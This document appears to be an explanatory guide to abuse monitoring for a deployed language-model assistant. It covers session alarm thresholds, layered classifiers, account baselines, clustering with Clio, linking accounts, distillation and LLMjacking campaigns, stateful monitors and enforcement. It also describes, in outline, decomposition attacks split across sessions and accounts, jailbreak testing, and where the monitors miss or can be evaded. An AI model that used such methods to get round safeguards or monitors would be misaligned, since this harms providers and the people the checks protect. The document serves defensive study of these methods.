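A monitor that gives a score after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each message in a harmless session had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, a ten-message session would have a 9.6% chance of setting off at least one. The retailer therefore has to set its alarm threshold using the false alarm rate for whole sessions.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give a simple way to do this. The company collects *n* sessions that it knows are harmless and runs the monitor on them. Here the monitor gives a safety score, so an alarm goes off when the latest score drops below a threshold. The company then picks the highest threshold for which

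(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

where *k* is the number of harmless sessions that would set off an alarm at any point, and *ε* is the false alarm rate the company will accept. With 999 harmless sessions and a target of 1%, the threshold can allow nine false alarms. A target of 0.1% allows none, and with fewer than 999 sessions the method can't promise 0.1% at all.

The guarantee holds on average over the samples the company might have collected. A stricter version holds for all but a chosen fraction of samples, but gives a more cautious threshold. Both assume that future sessions resemble the sampled ones, so a holiday rush or a new returns policy would be a good reason to collect a new sample and set the threshold again.

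This single-threshold method uses only the latest score. Schirmer and colleagues compared it with the e-valuator, an earlier method by Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) that accumulates evidence step by step and tests whether the total justifies an alarm. On solutions to mathematics problems, the e-valuator caught more of the wrong answers, but later than the single threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through. One version of the e-valuator also caught the largest number of harmful conversations in a set of multi-turn conversations, while the single threshold did best on single exchanges.

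The quality of the score seemed to matter more than the method. Every method caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations when the scores came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model. With a classifier trained for the task, on different data, the single threshold caught nearly all of them. If the retailer's fraud classifier is weak, a better statistical method won't make up for it.

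### Letting a cheap check choose what a costly one reads

A layered design runs a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flags. The first check can be very sensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same arrangement to keep delays short, with simple filters first and a language model for risky or ambiguous cases.

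The savings depend on both stages. In one of Anthropic's designs, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The average cost was therefore about 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything (0.33 + 0.10), and the first stage accounted for 77% of that average. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little. Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced the first stage with a probe that costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which cut the average cost about eightfold.

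Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, without letting it block anything. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 went to the second stage, and the system would have refused 50. It used 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of classifiers. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, but no universal jailbreak, which would work across a wide range of harmful requests. The system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Refund fraud looks much more like ordinary business, so the retailer shouldn't expect such a low rate of false alarms.

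Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a similar design for detecting cyberattacks. Their probe classifies the clear cases and sends those with middling scores to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. They also report a combination that beat the language model at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error were wide and most overlapped.

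The probe was weaker on attacks that developed over several messages. It missed 26% of them on its own, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. A simpler probe that averages over the whole text missed 63% of these attacks and 99% of attacks placed inside very long inputs. When a low-compute check scores a session as very likely harmless, the system does not pass that session to the better monitor.

The retailer should therefore choose its first stage with whole sessions in mind. Rules could flag any session with a large refund or a refund the customer never asked for, and the running total could flag any session that passes 3. A language model would then read the flagged sessions and judge what the assistant did. The retailer could also send the model a small random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how much abuse the first stage misses.

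## Detecting abuse spread across sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads one session at a time can catch only abuse that shows up within a session. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks, in separate chats, about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings and resale marketplaces. Each question is ordinary, but together they could be a plan to sell fake concert tickets. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case from 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic found the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

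Sometimes abuse consists of requests that are harmless in themselves. A single request for a list of search keywords is normal, but hundreds of automated accounts making the same request are probably part of a spam operation. Someone with a stolen API key may ask only innocent questions while the key's owner pays for them. To find such cases, a company has to compare sessions, and it can only go back as far as its records do.

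### Comparing an account with its usual behaviour

A baseline describes what an account or API key normally does. Five measurements are easy to collect: the number of requests, the hours they arrive, the mix of models used, and the shares of requests that the model refuses and that use tools. For each measurement, the company calculates a z-score, which is today's value minus the average, divided by the standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation).

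Suppose the retailer's buying department has its own key, which it uses to process suppliers' emails. It sends 2,000 requests on an average day. One day a thief sends another 900 on the same key, 612 of them at night and 828 to the provider's most expensive model. None of the thief's requests use tools, and the model refuses 51 of them. The numbers are invented. The last two columns compare the key with other companies' email-processing keys, which only the provider could do.

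| Measurement | Key's own average (standard deviation) | Day of the theft | z-score | Similar keys' average (standard deviation) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 (300) | 2,900 | +3.0 | 2,500 (1,000) | +0.4 |
| Share sent from midnight to 6 a.m. | 4% (2) | 24% | +10.0 | 10% (8) | +1.8 |
| Share sent to the most expensive model | 5% (3) | 32% | +9.0 | 20% (15) | +0.8 |
| Share refused | 0.5% (0.2) | 2.1% | +8.0 | 0.6% (0.3) | +5.0 |
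| Share using tools | 90% (4) | 62% | −7.0 | 70% (20) | −0.4 |
| Combined | | | 7.8 | | 2.4 |

The combined score is the square root of the average squared z-score, so an ordinary day scores about 1. The theft scores 7.8 compared with the key's own past, although the number of requests alone could be normal for a busy day. Only the refusals are unusual compared with similar keys, because usage varies more between companies than it does from day to day on one key.

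Detecting an account that has been abusive since it opened still requires comparing it with similar accounts. For example, a spam account that sends the same 500 requests every day shows no change from its past behavior.

Now suppose there is no thief, and the department launches a tool for comparing contracts. Requests rise to 6,000, 60% of them go to the expensive model, and the other shares stay the same. The combined score is 10.1, higher than for the theft, because the score measures change and legitimate changes can be very large. New customers are hard to score for a different reason. They have no history to compare against, and a first week of testing, with bursts of requests to several models at odd hours, looks unlike the traffic of established customers.

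An analyst can often tell these cases apart by checking which measurements changed. Refusals rose and tool use fell during the theft, but neither changed at the launch. The analyst can also quickly ask the buying department. Some thefts will not show this difference, because thieves often use stolen keys in ways that resemble legitimate use, as Auth0, a company that sells login software, warns.

The time window matters too, because a daily score catches a sudden burst but can miss a small excess that lasts for months. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) combines data over several time scales with experts' ratings of risk, and reports finding product abuse ten times more effectively. Its scores also come with explanations, which helped investigators improve the system. The retailer would want explanations too, because an analyst learns much more from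 "night-time use of the expensive model" than from a score of 7.8.

### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

Baselines cover only what somebody thought to measure. An alternative is to sort conversations into groups by content and see what turns up. Anthropic's summarising system, Clio, does this, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", such as the language and a short summary of the task. Its instructions tell it to leave private details out of the summary.
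2. Software converts each summary into an embedding and sorts the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of group centres. There can be thousands of groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. A further check removes descriptions in which a model finds any.
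4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by language, growth or safety score.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set about harmful or inappropriate subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, the more relevant figure for abuse monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test chats. People who checked 200 real conversations judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

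In the privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the auditors found no private information in the final groups. Their definition of private covered small organisations as well as individuals. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one sample and gives no mathematical guarantee.

It also doesn't apply when Anthropic uses Clio against abuse. For this work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check to find small groups of offenders. It can trace the results to individual accounts, and it limits access to a few authorised staff.

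One of these safety runs exposed a spam network. A large group of conversations from many accounts contained requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Clio also found accounts using an identical, elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their text enough to evade simple string matching.

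Anthropic also used the groups to check its existing classifiers. A classifier was probably oversensitive if it flagged many conversations that a model rated harmless, as happened with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

Clio finds patterns that many conversations share, so it does not help with a single extreme case. Anthropic takes no automatic action on its output. But Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, which is one day of the retailer's traffic, costs $48.81 at 2024 prices.

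Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for spotting coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but doesn't explain how either works. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a later provider report of classifiers that ban tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of their joining a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

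### Linking accounts to one operator

Clustering can show that accounts behave similarly. To find out whether one person or organisation runs them, a company looks for things the accounts share, but innocent people share all of these things too.

| Shared feature | Why one operator's accounts might share it | Who else might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Cards are harder to obtain than accounts | A family, or a company paying for its staff |
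| Network address or device | Servers and devices cost money | An office, a university or users of one VPN |
| Timing | One program hands out requests to all the accounts | A company spreading a job over its own keys |
| Near-identical prompts | A script fills in a template | Students with the same homework, or a team testing models |

Abusers reuse infrastructure to save money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a study of fraud on a commercial platform, found the same clusters of emulated devices and scripted environments behind different kinds of attack. In one case from 2025, attackers attached stolen credit cards to fake accounts in a Southeast Asian market. Police confirmed accounts in the low hundreds, while the detection system flagged thousands. The others may have belonged to accomplices the police never reached, or to customers whose accounts happened to resemble the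 attackers'.

The rarer a shared feature is among unrelated accounts, the more strongly it suggests that two accounts have the same operator. As an invented example, suppose the odds that two random accounts have the same operator are 1 to 10,000. If 60% of same-operator pairs share a network address but so do 3% of unrelated pairs, a shared address multiplies the odds by 20, to 1 to 500. If 30% of same-operator pairs share a payment card and only 0.01% of unrelated pairs do, a shared card multiplies the odds by another 3,000, to 6 to 1. This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent, which is wrong for a married couple who share both.

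Timing is a less obvious signal. An organisation that runs many accounts usually has a program that decides which key sends the next request, which Khilar calls a dispatcher. Suppose it serves eight workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request, and shares their requests among 40 keys. About eight keys are busy at any moment, because a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another. Forty independent users would behave differently. If each were busy a fifth of the time, the average would also be eight, but the number would often swing between about five and eleven. Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

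*R* = Var(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ) / (Var(*X*₁) + … + Var(*X*ₙ))

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key *i* and Var is the variance. Independent users give an *R* of about 1. Keys that take turns give less than 1.

The method works best when the provider already has some suspects. Starting from 20% of a group's keys, it ranked the remaining keys for several kinds of dispatcher with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. On real traffic from Chutes, a service that runs models for customers, it also found two actual relays, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose request counts were nearly identical. A search that started with no suspects failed to find rotating groups that Khilar had planted in the same traffic. Khilar also notes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it, and a legitimate company spreading its work over ten keys looks exactly like a campaign.

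In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added 50 coordinated accounts, none busier than a typical user, to weeks of real chat traffic. A monitor that compared accounts with each other caught campaigns built from ready-made datasets in 86% to 100% of the final test weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account alone had caught almost none in earlier tests. But when a few accounts ran a standard maths test, as a customer comparing models might, they set off one version of the monitor that compared accounts in about 80% of weeks.

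The 50 accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, far more than any large provider should expect. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector caught many of them while keeping false alarms under control. Prompts worked better for extending a list of known accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96% to 100% of them, but it used thresholds and a campaign size that a real provider wouldn't know.

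Monitoring for longer makes faint signals easier to detect. The best possible test needs about ln(1/*α*)/*D* weeks on average, where *α* is the acceptable false alarm rate and *D* measures how far weekly scores with a campaign differ from scores without one. With *α* at 1% and *D* at 0.5, the test takes about nine weeks. A provider that deletes text after 30 days could still run this test if it kept the weekly scores.

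A link between accounts gives the retailer a reason to investigate, but it should decide whether to act based on what those accounts did. Two students who share a hall of residence address and both report a missing parcel may be telling the truth, since parcels do go missing there.

### Campaigns to copy a model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distill a company's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude often could easily reach.

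| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
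| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure; the timing fitted its public product plans |

A typical prompt looked harmless, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it mixed different types of account. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

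Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and that other companies' observations supported some of them. It did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The claim that the activity was coordinated is easier to accept than the claim about who was behind it, because the evidence for coordination rests on patterns any provider could look for in its own logs.

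A detector tuned to one style of distillation may miss another. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) distinguishes campaigns that work through a field of knowledge topic by topic from those that give the model elaborate tasks and record its actions. It describes the second type as using long chains of tool calls, varying its queries very little, and tending to target models that are good at agentic work. These descriptions come from the design of a simulator, so they are hypotheses to check against real logs.

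### Stolen and resold access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies reached the model through proxy services, which resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Khilar's timing study cites a later campaign that passed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 each. Many of the people behind such requests may be asking ordinary questions, so a monitor can learn little from the content of a session.

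Other resellers steal access from paying companies, a practice known as LLMjacking. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* documents a campaign that found exposed systems, tested them, and sold access to them. According to Sysdig, a cloud-security company, the attackers used automated scans to find development servers open to the internet and interfaces without passwords. *Active Campaign Detected*, an unsigned web page about the same operation, describes a marketplace that offered discounted access to more than 30 model providers and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

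The attackers left the clearest traces while testing what they had stolen, which a reseller has to do before setting a price. The unsigned page reports that they tried placeholder keys, requested lists of the available models and checked the quality of the answers. The retailer's software always calls the same one or two models, so it never needs a list. A rule that flags any list request on the retailer's keys would take almost no resources to run and might give a warning before buyers start using the stolen access.

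Once buyers arrive, the key's usual pattern of use should start to change. Many strangers use a resold key at once, so its active hours spread out and its requests cover more subjects. Buyers may also send requests that the retailer's customers never would, which would raise the refusal rate, as happened with the buying department's key.

### Monitors that keep state across accounts

Most of the methods described so far produce leads for an analyst to follow up later. Researchers have also built "stateful" monitors, which keep a record of earlier requests and use it to assess each new one as it arrives.

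In Brown and colleagues' design, an ordinary monitor first scores the request. The system then compares the request's embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which is much faster than comparing it with every past request, and adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one. The system keeps each cluster's most suspicious transcripts. If the new request scores high, or the cluster's top scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the request alongside related transcripts from other accounts and decides whether to block it. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

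The researchers tested it on hacking exercises that one AI agent had divided among others, giving each only part of the task. An ordinary monitor caught about 20% of these, while at the same false positive rate it caught nearly all tasks split up within one session. The researchers then mixed the attacks into simulated traffic.

| Harmless conversations per malicious one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
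|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. These gains are modest, and they shrink as the share of harmless traffic grows. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would block 1,470 harmless sessions a day for the retailer, where probably far fewer than one in 100 sessions are abusive. Six testers spent two months trying to defeat the monitor and unexpectedly found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

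*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores account information altogether. Its encoder, a model that produces embeddings, is trained to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together even when the fragments look unrelated. TwinGate blocks a request if its embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request. A second encoder recognises near-duplicates of past requests and repeats the earlier decision, which keeps popular harmless questions from being flagged. TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful goals, meaning that it blocked at least one fragment of each, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came, on average, between the second and third fragments, when the attacker already had one or two answers.

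Memory limits how much request history TwinGate can keep. One 40 GB GPU held about 6 million requests before the system slowed sharply. That is 12 days of the retailer's traffic if customers send five messages per session. Merging similar requests extends this period, and performance held up when the stored data was only a quarter the size of the full history.

Liao and colleagues have a language model make the final decision. Their system retrieves the past queries most likely to serve the same purpose as the new one, and the model judges them all together. With one of the models they tested, raising the number of retrieved queries from one to five increased recall from 52% to 74%, while precision (the share of flagged queries that really were harmful) stayed at about 91%. Retrieving the right past queries is the difficult part. The top result came from the same task about 96% of the time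 when the other queries in the pool came from real chats, but only 77% of the time once the researchers added similar queries with other purposes.

Liao and colleagues warn that the system may retrieve unrelated questions, combine them into an apparent plot and block a harmless user. It also needs a searchable store of sensitive conversations, so they present it as a way to choose cases for review.

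Better retrieval cannot compensate for an inability to link accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that when attackers and ordinary users look equally new to a service, the service can stop more attacks only by blocking more ordinary users, unless it has an additional safeguard, such as reliable identity checks or a way to make each new identity harder to obtain. The retailer can use its refund requirements as such a safeguard. Anyone can open a chat window for free, but a refund requires a past order, a payment card and a delivery address, and a thief has to find new ones each time the retailer recognises the old ones.

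## Setting alert thresholds and acting on alerts

Suppose that 10 of the retailer's 100,000 daily sessions are abusive, and that its monitor catches 90% of abusive sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Many real monitors do worse. This monitor flags 9 abusive sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day, so reviewers have to read about 1,009 alerts to find the 9 that involve abuse.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are in fact abusive, which here is 1 in 10,000. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are abusive, depends on it heavily:

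precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The retailer's monitor has a precision of 0.9%, but the same monitor would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the sessions are abusive. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is common in their benchmark but rare in real life, so they avoid F1, a popular score that changes with the mix of harmful and harmless transcripts.

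If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing a day's 1,009 alerts takes 168 hours. The retailer would need 21 people reading alerts for eight hours each to find nine abusers.

### Adding a second check

A layered design sends those 1,009 alerts to a second monitor before any person reads them. Suppose the second monitor has 95% recall and the same 1% false positive rate.

| | Sessions it reads | Abusive sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision | Review time per day |
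|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Second check | 1,009 | 8.55 | 10 | 46% | 3.1 hours |

About 19 alerts remain, of which 8 or 9 are real, and one person can read them in a morning. Each check multiplies the odds of abuse by its recall divided by its false positive rate. The odds start at 1:9,999. The first check raises them 90-fold, to about 1:111, and the second raises them another 95-fold, to about 6:7. The second check also lowers recall slightly, from 90% to 85.5%.

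The multiplication assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, so the second check wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions even among those the first check flagged. That is optimistic, because the first check's false alarms are customers who look guilty, such as a woman who really has lost two parcels in a month and has asked for a refund four times. If the second check flags 20% of these customers, the retailer gets 209 alerts a day, which take 35 hours to read. If it flags all of them, it saves no time.

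Two language models can easily share a bias. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026) describes research on how older models label abuse. Chat models trained on human preferences labelled too much text as abusive, while models trained only to follow instructions labelled too little. Each bias ran in the same direction across several datasets. A retailer that checks one chat model's alerts with another chat model may therefore get little independent confirmation.

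The second check would work better with different information from the first, such as the carrier's delivery scan or the account's refund history. Staff should also measure how often both checks flag the same harmless cases. They can label a few hundred of the first check's alerts by hand, run the second check on the harmless ones and count how many it flags. This takes about a week and replaces the least certain number in the calculation with a measured one.

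### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more abuse and creates more work, so the right setting depends on what a review costs and what a miss costs. A session is worth reviewing when

probability of abuse > cost of a review / cost of a miss

Reviewing an alert for ten minutes costs $6.67 if the reviewer costs $40 an hour. If missing an abusive session would cost the retailer a $39 kettle, the review is worth its cost when the session has at least a 17% chance of being abusive. If a miss would let a thief take over an account and spend $5,000, a 0.13% chance is enough. This calculation assumes that the review comes in time to prevent the loss and that the monitor's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 17% of sessions scored 17% turn out to be abusive. Many monitors' scores aren't calibrated, so the retailer has to check them against cases it has already decided.

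The next table applies the same reasoning to different settings of the second check. The "middle" row repeats the figures from the example above, and the figures in the other rows are invented to go with them.

| Setting of the second check | Abusive sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Review time per day | Cost of each extra catch, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6.5 | 2 | 1.4 hours | |
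| Middle | 8.55 | 10 | 3.1 hours | $33 |
| Loose | 8.85 | 60 | 11.5 hours | $1,100 |
| No second check | 9 | 1,000 | 168 hours | $42,000 |

For $39 refunds, the middle setting roughly breaks even. Two reviewers with six hours each could handle the loose setting, but saving each additional kettle would cost $1,100 of their time.

The retailer can't sensibly put a price on missing some harms, such as a customer's threat to shoot a delivery driver. Pramod and colleagues' approach is more useful in these cases. The company decides how many false alarms it has time to review, then picks the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit. The retailer should put threats in a separate queue with its own threshold, so that they never wait behind a morning's worth of other alerts.

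The budget should also leave reviewers some spare time. With an average of 19 alerts a day, chance alone will produce a day with 27 or more about once a month, and a sale or a postal strike will push the number higher. Without spare time, the queue grows and reviewers start to skim.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

The retailer's staff read the alerts and learn which were wrong, so they have a good idea of the false positive rate. They can't measure recall directly from the alerts, because nobody reads the sessions that raised no alert.

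Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is a poor way to estimate how much rare abuse the monitor misses. If staff read 300 and find no abuse, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the rate of abuse in unflagged sessions at 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. One per cent of the retailer's traffic is 1,000 sessions a day, so the monitor could still be missing about that many. To show that it misses fewer than 10 a day, staff would have to read 30,000 sessions and find no abuse in any of them, which would take 5,000 hours.

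Sampling the sessions where abuse would do damage takes far less work. Perhaps 3,000 of the day's sessions end in a refund. If reviewers found no fraud in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged refund sessions, the retailer could put the upper limit on missed refund fraud at about three cases a day. Reviewing that sample would take 500 hours, or five hours a day for 100 days. If the monitor does miss one or two cases a day, the sample would probably include at least one, and the engineers could learn a lot from it. The sample can't find abuse that involves no refund, so the retailer still needs a small sample of all other sessions.

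Planted test cases also measure recall. Staff write abusive sessions, run them through the live assistant from test accounts that cannot move money, and count how many lead to the right decision. Reviewers know that some cases are planted but not which ones, so the test covers their decisions as well as the software. If the system catches 43 of 50, its recall on cases of that kind is about 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 73% to 94%. However, staff can plant only the kinds of abuse they think of. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmarks have the same weakness, since nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, and that test results therefore probably overstate safety.

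The retailer can also use complaints to estimate the total amount of fraud. Suppose that in one month the monitor finds 255 confirmed cases, card companies and customers report 60, and 51 appear on both lists. The monitor found 51 of the 60 reported cases, or 85%. If that share holds for all fraud, the total is 255 / 0.85 = 300. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Here the estimate is probably too low, because clumsy fraud is easier for everyone to notice, which makes the two lists overlap more than they would by chance.

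### Responding to an alert

After the second check, about half the retailer's alerts are real. If the retailer banned every account that reached this stage, it would ban about 3,100 abusers and 3,650 innocent customers a year. So it should let software take only steps that are quick to undo, and have a person approve the rest.

| Response | When it fits | What it does to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
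| Block one reply or tool call | One suspicious action, such as a refund nobody requested | She has to ask again or wait for a member of staff |
| Warn | Repeated attempts at something the assistant has refused | She feels accused |
| Slow the account down | Dozens of attempts in a few minutes | She waits, which matters if her problem is urgent |
| Require an identity check | Signs of a stolen account, or a run of refund claims | She hands over personal documents, or gives up because she has none |
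| Suspend | Serious harm that may still be under way | She can't reach her orders or the money the retailer owes her |
| Ban | Deliberate abuse that a person has confirmed | She loses the account for good, and relatives who share her card or address may lose theirs |

A warning has a drawback for the retailer too, since a real abuser learns from it that they were detected. Slowing the account is less likely to alert them.

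When a planted review causes a refund, the retailer should cancel the refund, remove the review and leave the customer's account alone.

OpenAI uses a similar ladder for ChatGPT. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that software flags a conversation and trained staff then read it in context, including patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for a closer look, or ban the user, which may extend to the person's other accounts. In October OpenAI added some milder steps. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A novelist writing a violent plot could lose a conversation this way, which is annoying but much better than losing the account.

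### Appeals, and researchers who look like attackers

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the customer knows that the company acted against her and roughly why. If she is told that her account was suspended because of three refund claims in November, she can reply that one of them was her sister's, which she couldn't do if the notice said only "You broke our terms." The company can leave out the exact threshold, since disclosing it would mostly help abusers.

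Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal, using the session log. The company should also set a deadline for the decision, because a customer who waits three months to get her account back will probably have switched to another service. If the appeal succeeds, the company should remove the flag from her record so that later monitoring doesn't count it against her.

OpenAI lets people appeal bans and describes its review as one that confirms the outcome. That wording is a little discouraging, and the company gives neither a time limit nor the share of bans it reverses. A reversal rate would be informative, but it isn't a false positive rate, because many innocent people never appeal and many guilty people do.

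Kath and colleagues describe language model systems that summarise long evidence for reviewers and draft explanations that cite the relevant policy. They also describe auditing past decisions for bias against particular groups. For example, customers who write in their second language may repeat themselves more often when the assistant misunderstands them, so the retailer could check whether they get more fraud alerts.

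Good security testing produces the same signals as abuse. A researcher rewords a refused request twenty times, opens a second account to see whether the trick still works, and asks for a refund she isn't owed. Every monitor in this example ought to flag her. If the retailer bans her, it may lose the report she was about to send, and she may publish her findings instead.

The retailer can't exempt anyone who claims to be a researcher, since thieves would make the same claim. It can check its vulnerability inbox before it bans anyone, and give researchers a way to register their test accounts in advance. The account's behavior also helps staff tell researchers from thieves. A researcher usually tests on her own orders and stops once she has shown that the flaw exists. Someone who collects 15 refunds and keeps the money is not doing research, even if he later claims to be. While staff are unsure,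 they can switch off refunds for the account and leave the rest of it working.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and not told the police.

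Most of this sequence comes from a letter that O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, sent to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer her, because they did not see the credible and imminent planning that a referral required. She had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

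The content of the chats is less certain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that she described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers 30 complaints filed in September by survivors and victims' families. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role.

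OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company told CityNews that it tries to avoid over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

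Within a week, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the same account. The words "imminent and credible" remain in the policy, but OpenAI applies them more flexibly. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary dated some of these changes to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

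The number of referrals has since risen sharply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the earlier figure at about 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. If both figures measure the same thing, the annual rate is now at least 25 times the earlier one.

### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

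British Columbia argued for a lower threshold in court when it sued OpenAI in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Part of the argument is that a needless police visit is bad, but eight deaths are far worse. A ban is also a poor substitute for a referral, because it leaves the person free to carry on elsewhere, as Van Rootselaar did with her second account, and may stop the company from seeing what they are planning.

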